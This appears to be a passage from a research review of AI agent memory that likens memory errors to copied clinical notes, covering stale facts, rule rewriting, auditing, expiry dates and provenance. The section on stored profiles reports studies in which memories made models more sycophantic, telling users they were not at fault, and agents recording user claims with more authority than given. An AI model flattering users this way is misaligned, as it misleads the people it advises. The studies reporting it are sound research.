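Fixed procedures produced the lessons in these tests, and a capable agent might maintain its memory better with full control over it. Zhang and colleagues gave four models this control through a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete anything in its memory. They tested each model on 50 puzzles at several points during 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
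|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models ended below their best scores. The paper also says every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above that level.

The declines are probably smaller than they look. The best of several scores is partly due to luck, so the last score would usually be lower even if the memory stayed equally good. With 50 puzzles, the 10-point drop for Claude Sonnet 5 is five answers. The 22-point drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to chance.

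Changing the instructions given to the model that uses the lessons recovered part of the loss. In one test, automatic prompt optimisation raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt described the stored strategy as "only a tentative hint", to be ignored if it conflicted with the examples. This made the model rely less on the lessons but did not change the lessons themselves.

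### Rewriting with the original log at hand

Rewriting can also improve a memory, especially if the model can check its notes against the originals. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes doing this through dreaming, the background review of past sessions that OpenAI also uses. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives an example from Pokémon Red. Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap. During dreaming, it compared the note with the log and corrected the mistake, and it then got past the obstacle.

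In Zhang and colleagues' forced updates, by contrast, the model no longer had the earlier solutions when it revised the lessons drawn from them, so it could not go back to them to restore a condition missing from a lesson.

Anthropic also tested a wiki, a set of linked summary pages that Claude had written about a large collection of company documents. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions with the wiki and a search tool, compared with 53% with search alone. The wiki brought no clear benefit on another task, where a single document usually contained the answer. This suggests that consolidation is most useful when an answer depends on several sources, although 25 questions is a small test.

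### How a deleted rule comes back

Keeping the logs has its own risk, because they record what an agent did under its old rules and can bring back an error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) introduced the term "error reproduction" for this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

Suppose a household agent has stored the rule "search all the cabinets before using the microwave". The rule wastes time, but the agent follows it in ten tasks and completes eight of them. Someone then deletes the rule, but the ten logs remain, and the eight successful ones all begin with a search of the cabinets. When the model next summarizes what its successes have in common, it writes the rule again, now with a recent date and eight successes to support it. Using only successful logs would not prevent this, because the tasks succeeded in spite of the rule.

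Wang and colleagues break the risk into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the logs behind a new rule include one made under a bad rule, *α* the chance that the new rule is then bad too, and *η* the chance that the system saves it. The chance of storing a bad new rule by this route is

*q* × *α* × *η*.

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 18% each time the model writes a rule. Leaving out every log made under a bad rule would reduce *q* to zero, and checking rules before saving them would lower *η*.

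The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive but weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as bad if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of six settings, rules were more likely to be flagged if they were drawn from tasks in which the agent had seen a flagged rule, with a largest gap of 55 percentage points. But a harmless rule may be flagged because agents retrieve it for difficult tasks. New rules drawn from those tasks will also be used for difficult tasks, so they may be flagged too. The researchers acknowledge that they did not show one bad rule causing another.

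### Guidance that the agent discards after use

Wang and colleagues' solution, Anti-Persistence, keeps logs and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar records. It can read them as they are or first use them to write guidance, such as a plan based on past successes or a list of mistakes from past failures. It deletes the guidance after the task.

To choose between these options, the agent looks at up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option a score:

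score = average result + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of similar tasks, and *n* is how many of them used that option. A success counts as 1, minus a small penalty if the agent had to write guidance. The second term is a bonus that is larger for options with little evidence so far. With ten similar tasks, the bonus is 0.54 for an option used twice and 0.38 for one used four times.

The researchers compared this design with three kinds of permanent memory in three simulated environments (a household, an online shop and school science experiments), using three open models.

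| What the memory keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Logs, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Logs only | 53.5% |
| Logs and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

Anti-Persistence did better than logs alone in all nine combinations of model and environment. Adding permanent rules to the logs made results worse in seven of the nine. The clearest exception was Google's Gemma model on the science tasks, where logs with rules scored 56.3%, Anti-Persistence 54.1%, and logs alone 51.7%. The Anti-Persistence score varied by about 6 points between runs, so the top two are close to a tie.

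A more direct test changed only whether the agent kept its guidance. With Meta's Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, success was 54.7% when the agent discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it for later tasks. In the other three comparisons, discarding it raised success by 3 to 12 points. This is good evidence against keeping such guidance by default, but it doesn't show that error reproduction is the reason, because guidance written for one task may suit the next one badly.

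Discarding everything also discards good rules. In a small test with 30 tasks, a model succeeded in 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules written in advance, and 20% with incorrect ones. Compared with having no rules, the model completed five more tasks with the correct rules and one fewer with the incorrect ones. When GPT-5.5 checked new rules before a shopping agent stored them, success with a rules-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the checked rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

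Keeping a log of past attempts worked better than writing general lessons in some tests but not in others. In the simulated household, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91% of the time with a log in which each attempt was summarised once and never rewritten, compared with 57% to 75% for three methods that write general lessons. But in a test with simulated phone and computer apps, one of those three methods beat every version of the log for Claude Haiku 4.5.

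Outside these simulations, *Agentics* (theahura, 2026) reports that searchable transcripts of past sessions did not help with programming tasks when the agent had other sources of context. The post's opening gives no figures, but the software developer who wrote it had built a product around such transcripts, so the conclusion went against their commercial interest.

### Does a larger memory distract an agent?

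A memory can grow without being rewritten, and the effect of size alone is harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate it by adding unsolved puzzles to the prompt. When the prompt grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 for GPT-5.4, differences that could be due to chance. Even the shorter prompt was very long, so the test doesn't show how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy.

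Somewhat relevant text may distract a model more than text it can easily ignore. When Wang and colleagues had their agent retrieve ten records instead of five, success fell from 96.0% to 91.3% in the household and from 54.0% to 48.7% in the shop. Success was lower still when the agent retrieved only one record. The researchers suspect the extra records were less relevant but did not test this.

The best-known example of a memory that grew too large comes from Anthropic's report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 played Pokémon Red for 10,000 steps and wrote 413 memory files about battles, items and characters. Much of this information soon went out of date, and the model put a lot of effort into searching the files. It won one badge (a marker of progress in the game). Claude Fable 5 kept nine files with strategies, plans and rules it had checked, and won four badges.

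The comparison is weak evidence about memory size because the models were so different. Fable 5 is much newer and more capable than Sonnet 3.7, and would probably have got further with any memory. It may also be better at choosing what to write down. Separating the effect of memory size from that of the model would require giving Fable 5 the 413 files or limiting Sonnet 3.7 to nine. According to 杨, Anthropic also found that models benefited less from memory when they had to record only their failures, so a shorter memory is not always better.

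Instruction files for coding agents provide better evidence. Many programmers keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with their project, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) compared agents with and without such files, some written by developers and some by models. The files did not generally help agents complete more tasks, and they raised costs by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions well, but overviews of the project did not help them. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) attributes the added cost to agents with these files exploring more of the project and running more tests.

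Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The experiment could rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, but not smaller ones. Most failures came from bad implementation, not from a lack of information that a file could have supplied.

These results suggest that unnecessary notes harm an agent differently from how note bloat harms a clinician. A clinician with too much to read skips most of it, while a coding agent reads the whole file and follows instructions that the task does not require. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view of its own instructions. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its more advanced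 models.

A single outdated instruction can do harm. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to find only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field then began to appear in other forms, and the tool left it out for months. He saw no error message and noticed only because colleagues kept sending him papers that the tool should have found.

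A memory that only grows will collect more such lines. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that added entries without removing any scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The correct solutions to Zhang and colleagues' puzzles never went out of date, which favoured keeping everything.

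### Copying keeps the words, paraphrase changes them

Clinicians mostly reuse text word for word, so a copied sentence can become outdated but keeps its wording. If the first note contains "possible reaction to penicillin", so does the hundredth copy. But people can drop the "possible" when they restate a diagnosis in their own words, as happens in diagnosis momentum.

A model that consolidates its notes paraphrases them every time. For example, a user might write, "I got a rash on amoxicillin, but my doctor thinks it was the virus." The model saves "User had a rash while taking amoxicillin; doctor suspects a virus." A later update shortens this to "User had a rash from amoxicillin," and another merges it into a list of allergies. Each version is close to the one before it, but the last contradicts what the doctor thought.

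Even small losses add up over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. Rewriting can also remove false details, as Xiao and colleagues found when summaries were rewritten. But they tracked only the errors they had planted, and Zhang and colleagues measured only how well the memory worked, so neither experiment shows whether rewriting makes a memory more accurate overall.

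Paraphrase also makes an error harder to trace. A hospital can find every copy of "moves all extremities" with a text search, but a search for "doctor suspects a virus" would not find the allergy entry that came from it, because the two have no words in common.

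## Do AI models defer to what the notes already say?

An allergy entry that no longer records the doctor's doubts does less harm if the model reading it also uses other evidence. Clinicians don't always consider other evidence when they read a colleague's diagnosis, and models may likewise rely on stored text alone.

A model can be right to rely on a note that turns out to be wrong. If a note wrongly says that a man takes a blood thinner, and an assistant has no other information about his drugs, it should warn him about ibuprofen. A model gives a note undue weight if it follows the note despite better evidence in the prompt, or if the note changes its answer to an unrelated question. Many published failure rates combine cases of undue weight with cases of reasonable trust.

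### Misleading details in clinical cases

In an early comparison, *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT 42 written cases that 265 Dutch residents had diagnosed in five older experiments. In each experiment, a distraction had made the residents less accurate. In three, the distraction was part of the case, either a detail that suggested the wrong disease or a description of the patient as aggressive or distrustful. In the other two, the residents first assessed something separate, such as a Wikipedia article about a disease, and then diagnosed patients who seemed to have that disease but didn't.

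| Distraction | Residents' accuracy, without and with it | GPT-4's accuracy, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading detail at the start of the case | 54%, 39% | 58%, 25% |
| Misleading detail at the end of the case | 54%, 44% | 58%, 34% |
| Disruptive patient (first experiment) | 64%, 54% | 67%, 50% |
| Disruptive patient (second experiment) | 51%, 41% | 63%, 50% |
| Earlier patient with a similar-looking disease | 55%, 39% | 75%, 75% |
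| Article about a similar-looking disease | 70%, 56% | 50%, 50% |

When the case included the distraction, accuracy fell by an average of 21 percentage points for GPT-4 and 12 for the residents. GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from the residents' in any of the three experiments.

These cases did not include an earlier doctor's diagnosis, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnosis momentum. Some of the misleading details were also real evidence. In one case of stomach cancer, the added text described a smoker who had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and whose father had had a stomach ulcer. Those are good reasons to suspect an ulcer, so a model is partly right to take them into account. The same kind of detail misled models more at the start of a case than at the end, which is harder to justify because its position doesn't change its value as evidence.

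The earlier patient and the article did not affect GPT-4's answers, even when Schmidt and colleagues asked it to keep the earlier patients in mind. An entry in agent memory is probably more like a detail in the case than like either of these, because the software presents it as information about the current user. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

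### An old fact beside a newer one

An assistant may give an outdated answer because it disregarded the newer entry or because the software never retrieved it. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) studied retrieval separately, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, the store contained a statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rode for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches both equally well. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, software that ranks statements by similarity in meaning put an outdated one first for 53% of questions.

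Sorting the two best matches by date put the current fact first for 92.5% of questions, but the outdated fact usually remained among the five statements retrieved. To measure the effect of these outdated facts, Murshed compared two systems that agreed on the top-ranked statement for every question and differed only in the other statements they retrieved. When the statements carried no dates, the two systems' accuracy differed by 29.5 points with one answering model and 65.6 points with another.

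These effects are large, but they aren't evidence of undue weight, because a model given two teams and no dates has little basis for choosing between the teams.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered the statements and explained in the prompt that a higher number meant a newer statement, which overrode any older one that conflicted with it. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model four statements. One version contained the newest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

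Both models, from Alibaba's open Qwen family, answered every question correctly in the first version. In the second, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 wrong answers gave the outdated fact.

This is a close test of undue weight, since the prompt contained everything the models needed. An important weakness is that the benchmark's facts are artificial, and the outdated one is often true in the real world. In one example, the newer statement names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the older one names Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author. The models' training may therefore have supported the old note. Training alone was not enough to produce the error, because both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the old note was absent. But the effect might be smaller for facts such as a user's former dentist or old address,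 which training does not support.

Retrieving more text made the problem worse. In a separate test with 100 questions, Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from about 4 statements to about 34. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest fact was always included. On questions where the text also contained an outdated answer, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. The outdated answer was present at both lengths, so the extra statements seem to have made it even harder for the model to pick the current one, much as note bloat may do for a clinician.

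### When the change is only implied

People seldom announce that something they once said no longer holds. Chao and colleagues give the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. They tested each such change with three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second asks for help that depends on it, such as a commuting plan for the week. The third takes the old fact for granted, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".

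The new information may concern the same subject as the old fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in a new flat in Portland. It may also concern a different subject, as in the broken leg example. The table shows the share of correct answers for the best model tested and the best open model.

| Model and type of change | Asks about the old fact | Needs the current fact | Takes the old fact for granted |
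|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same subject | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, different subject | 69% | 55% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, same subject | 76% | 39% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, different subject | 42% | 23% | 3.5% |

Both models could often identify a fact as outdated when asked, yet they built plans on it when the question assumed it was still true. Some of this is deference to the question rather than to the old note. If a user asks for help with a bicycle "I ride every day", that is the most recent statement about cycling, and the leg injury in the notes may have healed. The best reply would mention the injury and ask about it, but a model that simply helps isn't necessarily giving an old entry too much weight.

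Some of the changes in the test are also less strongly implied than its expected answers require. In another example, a user who is used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday.

Neutral requests, such as the one for a commuting plan, are better evidence because they don't mention the old fact. Chao and colleagues examined these requests in LightMem, a memory system that ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. LightMem retrieved the new information for 67.8% of them, but even when it did, 78.6% of the answers failed.

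Much of the trouble began earlier, when LightMem stored the new information. In 60.5% of cases, it found the old entry among the three closest matches, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new information, like the psychiatric diagnoses that clinicians doubted but left on the record.

Whenever new information arrives, a prototype by the same researchers checks whether each related entry still holds. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the questions that mention the old fact. On neutral requests, the prototype scored only 32% for changes on the same subject and 43% for the others. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a later method that revises the draft answer to fit the user's changed circumstances. That method raised the score on this benchmark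 from 0.686 to 0.736 but brought no gain on a harder set of cases.

### Summaries that keep a contradicted claim

A model that summarises a patient's chart may have to handle many such conflicts at once. The injured motorcyclist's chart contained "moves all extremities" in six days of doctors' notes and one nurse's entry that he could not move his legs. A summary could repeat the doctors' version, report the conflict, or describe the copied examination as out of date. A model that counted the six notes as six separate examinations would make the double-counting mistake described earlier for clinicians.

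Poikarayil and colleagues always set one old statement against one new one, so their results don't show whether six copies would sway a model more than one. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same chart with the false statement in one, three or six notes. If the model's summaries repeated the statement more often when there were more copies, even though the notes were plainly copied, the model would be counting the same evidence several times.

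In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite a short summary of their progress at every step, using the previous summary, the last action and the newest observation. In one run in a simulated science laboratory, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed the agent in the kitchen and the pot empty. The new summary corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

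The claim then remained through further updates, even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. It eventually became vague and disappeared, but no summary ever recorded that the pot was empty. The recorded location became wrong again after the agent had corrected it.

The agent had no good reason to keep the claim, because the contrary evidence was in the same prompt. But Choi and colleagues picked this run afterwards to illustrate the problem, and the agent used a small model with three billion parameters. The example shows that an inherited claim can outlast direct evidence against it, but it doesn't show that this is common. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, planted errors gradually faded from rewritten summaries.

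### Imitating earlier attempts

Some agents store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience-following", which helps if the old solution was right but spreads the error if it was wrong.

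The researchers tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. All three started with a small set of examples.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
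| Attempts that another model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues also ran a version that replaced each stored path with the correct one. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the ordinary and the corrected memory widened as it did more tasks. An error in one stored attempt had influenced later attempts, which were then stored too.

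Errors spread through copied notes in this way, but this is weak evidence that agents give notes undue weight. The software stored failed attempts without labelling them as failures, and presented all the stored attempts as examples to learn from. An agent that imitates one is mostly doing what its designers intended, so the fault lies in the missing labels.

### Do stored profiles make models more agreeable?

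A profile can also influence an answer when it has little or no relevance to the question. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers condensed each student's conversation into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

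| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the full conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

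In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, although it can't have contained more information about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect that this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. A student's profile is rarely evidence about who was at fault in a quarrel, so the models gave it too much weight. Some of the effect may have nothing to do with the user, since Gemini became 9 points more agreeable even after long conversations that contained no personal details.

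In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report far higher failure rates. They tested 18 models, giving them a set of memories and a question in each case. In 200 cases, a stored belief could bias an answer that should have been objective, and the median model failed 97.8% of them. In another 200, memories from one part of the user's life could intrude on a question about another, and the median failure rate was 53%. Memories about education and formative experiences intruded most often on questions about health. Hospital notes can have a similar effect, as when nurses thought a heart attack less likely in a patient with psychosis.

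Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. GPT-5.2, the best model on both measures, failed 36% of the belief cases when judged on one answer and 59% when judged on three. Models failed about 30% of these cases even without memories. The remaining failures seem to come from the content of the memories, because failures fell sharply when the researchers swapped in memories from unrelated cases.

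Withholding memories reduces the problem, but models then fail far more often to use memories that would help. When the software passed on only memories that closely matched the question, the average failure rate on the belief cases fell from 88% to 14%. But when a memory would have helped, the models failed to use it properly 97% of the time, up from 20%.

### When an agent writes down what the user claims

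Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let agents write their own memory, whereas researchers supplied it in the tests of stored profiles. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a claim or stated a preference in one chat, and the agent then entered a new chat where it could see its notes but not the earlier conversation. In one task, the user insisted that discarding belongings is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as the user's preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent recommended that the client catalogue every item using this method.

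Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. The agent chose what to save, so runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. An agent that readily accepts a claim may be more likely to write it down and to side with it later, so the note may account for only part of the gap. A judging model decided which answers relied on the claim. Such reliance isn't always an error, since the user may want a genuine preference reused.

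In 38.8% of runs, the saved note presented the claim with more authority than the user had given it, which is the most interesting result for diagnosis momentum. The triage nurse in the invented case made the same change by dropping the question mark from "?migraine". The later chat contains only the stronger version, so a model that trusts the note may be reasoning well from misleading information.

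Newer models failed much less often. With the Hermes-Agent framework, GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 15.2%. With the other framework, OpenClaw, the rates were 53.5% and 12.7%. Even in the newer generations, the failure rate was more than twice as high when the agent had saved the claim.

Mao and colleagues also tried to undo the effect in one model, MiniMax-M3. Editing the saved note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. But on later questions about the claim's subject, editing the note only reduced failures from 36.3% to 30.3% with Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% with OpenClaw. A strong instruction not to save such claims reduced failures to the level seen when the agent had saved nothing.

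## Which clinical audits and remedies suit agent memory?

Hospitals look for errors by comparing a sample of notes with other records, and the same method should work for finding false entries in agent memory. It may even be easier there, because an entry is often a single sentence and the raw log usually contains the conversation it came from. Few patient charts include a recording of what the patient said.

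### Auditing a sample of entries

A developer or researcher could audit a memory store in five steps:

1. Draw entries at random from many users who have agreed to take part. Entries that could cause serious harm, such as allergies, need a separate sample because a random draw will contain few of them.
2. Compare each entry with the raw log and quote the passage that supports it.
3. Ask the user or consult an outside record to find out whether the entry is true now and whether it was true when the model wrote it.
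4. Classify each error as false when written, stale, or about the wrong person.
5. Read the entry's earlier versions. If the first version was already wrong, the error began at the write stage. If a later version introduced it, it began at the update stage.

An entry can pass the second step and fail the third, as with the peanut allergy that belonged to the user's friend. For the second step, auditors could use the five-point scale from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, which runs from "directly stated" to "unsupported or contradicted". Two people who rated 50 ChatGPT entries with it agreed 99% of the time.

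When an entry is stale, the auditor should also check whether the user ever mentioned the change that made it out of date. If so, the system missed an update. If not, no stage failed, and better software for writing entries would not have helped.

A sample of entries can't reveal omissions, so the auditor also needs a list of facts that the memory should contain. *Ground Truth First* (2026) did this for 11 invented users with scripted life stories. The researchers marked each fact as correct, distorted or absent, and listed hallucinations and misattributions separately. The better of two methods for writing the memory recorded 84.5% of the facts correctly, with 4.0 errors per audit, compared with 74.6% and 8.5 errors for the other. The better method processed about 4.6 times as much text to write the memory.

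With real users, an auditor should count a missing fact as an omission only if the user disclosed it. The assistant may never have raised the subject, so *MemAudit* (2026) checks the transcript before attributing an omission to the memory.

An agent can give wrong answers even when its memory store is perfect. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of the errors made with three memory systems occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant entry. A full audit would therefore sample answers as well as stored entries. For each wrong answer, *SAGE* (2026) looks for the first stage that failed, beginning with whether the fact was in memory. If no earlier stage failed, it classifies the error as an answer failure, but this group can also include correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

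### How many entries are enough?

Suppose an auditor checks 60 entries and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 5%, which would mean about 500 errors in a store of 10,000 entries. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 60 entries is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. In general, if *n* checked entries contain no errors, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*.

The auditor would need to check 300 entries without finding an error to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 1%. If the auditor finds three errors in 60 entries, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

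These figures assume independent entries. Sixty entries from two users mostly describe those two users, and several may come from one mistake. Sampling makes little sense for a single account, because the user can usually read every entry.

### Who can say what is true?

The Oregon reviewer could check a note against the log of doses given. Most facts about an assistant's user have no such record, and the best reference standard depends on the kind of fact. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) distinguish facts that an outside source can settle, such as a restaurant's opening hours, from matters on which the user is the authority, such as what "make it like last time" refers to.

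| Subject of the entry | Reference standard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, plan or relationship | The user | People change their minds |
| Prescription or diagnosis | Pharmacy or medical record | The record may contain a copied error |
| Opening hours, prices, software versions | A current outside source | The answer soon goes out of date |
| What an agent did | The log of its actions | The log may not explain why |
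| A lesson from a task | Repeated attempts with and without the lesson | Many runs cost money |

An auditor should ask the user an open question before showing them the entry. In the invented case of the man with the broken hip, asking "Are you still taking your blood thinner?" could reproduce the error. Asking "Which medicines do you take?" is less likely to, though he may still repeat what the hospital told him.

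### Attaching the source to every entry

Clinical experts convened by ECRI recommended making the source of copied text available to its readers. For agent memory, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes that every entry carry its source type, time, author, supporting evidence, update history, the operation that produced it and a level of confidence. It also recommends separating what the system observed from what it inferred, which would mark an entry such as "User likes Nirvana" as an inference.

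A source is useful only if somebody opens it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave AI agents six one-line memories about a business and let them open the sources of two before making a decision. One memory was a warning that a discount had lost customers and must not be used again. That ban had been withdrawn in a newer record, which the agent would see if it opened the memory's source.

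When a memory contained an outdated warning, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the memory's source in only about one run in five. When the researcher removed the warning, they opened the source in about 70% of runs. The firm statement seems to have discouraged checking. With the warning in place, the agents made the decision supported by the current record in 34 of 150 runs. When the researcher used one of the two checks to show them the right source, they made that decision 145 times. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

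Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory did not clearly change which sources the agents opened. Telling the agents to prioritize memories that limit a possible action worked much better, raising the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89 percentage points. But the outdated memory in that test limited the most tempting action, so the instruction suited the problem unusually well. An outdated fact about a user's address would need a different instruction.

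This result is a reason to doubt that displaying provenance alone would help much in hospitals either, because a hurried reader who sees a date on every line still may not know which line to question.

### Keeping the original words

An old note in the chart exposed the "PE" mistake, and an agent's raw log can likewise expose an error in a memory entry. Some of the memory repairs described earlier were possible only because the system had kept that log.

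A shorter alternative is to store the user's own sentence beside each entry. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, tested one kind of detail this could preserve. Someone who says "I am working at Corvida" may mean a temporary job, but a model often stores "The user works at Corvida". In 210 of 381 matched pairs, three models changed "am working" to "works" while keeping the plain form of "I work at Corvida". They never made only the opposite change, from "work" to "is working".

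The wording affected what some models did later. Given a dated note and a request that depended on it, GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes. This difference disappeared when another model wrote the notes as free text, and returned when each note also contained the user's original words. Kimi K2.6, however, acted more often on the "is working" notes. Panthi and colleagues did not measure whether acting without asking led to mistakes, so although the experiment shows that original wording preserves evidence, it does not show that models use it well.

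Keeping raw logs carries a privacy risk because they hold far more than the facts worth remembering. Even among the short ChatGPT entries in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a model classified 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, most often about health. A user who deletes a conversation may also expect its text to be gone. Storing one sentence per entry exposes less than keeping a full log, but the sentence may lack the context needed to recognize a joke or a question asked for a friend.

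### Expiry and recheck dates

The Maryland template leaves the examination section empty, so yesterday's findings in effect expire overnight. This is the closest clinical precedent for an expiry date on memory entries. An assistant can't examine its user daily, and most facts about a person stay true longer than examination findings do, so each kind of entry needs its own expiry interval.

If 2% of people change jobs each month, an entry about someone's job has a 78% chance (0.98^12) of still being right after a year. To keep that chance above 90%, the assistant would have to recheck the job about every five months. A cough might need a recheck after a week, while a date of birth needs none. These intervals are illustrative.

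Printing the expiry date in the entry may not be enough. In one of Panthi and colleagues' tests, models used at least 59 of 60 facts whose stated end month had already passed. In another, models saw the note's date and today's date and could answer "unknown", and they gave that answer for nearly all expired facts. The two tests differed in several ways, so it is unclear which change helped. It would be safer for the software to withhold an expired entry or mark it as unconfirmed than to rely on the model to compare dates.

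An empty expiry field can also mislead models. When the researchers displayed one as "valid until: not set", models became more confident that temporary-sounding facts were still true.

Outdated preferences can do serious harm if they stay in an agent's memory. In *TEPA* (2026), after users reversed their preferences, agents that added new entries without removing the old ones succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for agents with no memory. A method that revoked outdated preferences avoided this drop but did no better overall than having no memory.

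When a note expires, the result should normally be a check instead of deletion. If an assistant silently deletes a note about a real peanut allergy after a year, expiry is more dangerous than the stale entries it was meant to prevent.

### Asking before a costly action

Surgical teams confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation before they begin, even if the notes are clear. An assistant could similarly confirm the relevant facts in its memory before it spends money, contacts someone or gives advice that depends on a medical fact.

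A simple rule is for the assistant to check an entry with the user when the expected loss from an error outweighs the inconvenience of the question. An audit could supply the error rate needed to estimate that loss. If an entry has a 5% chance of being wrong and the assistant is about to use it to book a non-refundable £400 flight, the expected loss is £20, and most people would rather answer a question. If the same entry affects only a music playlist, the question is probably more of a nuisance than the mistake.

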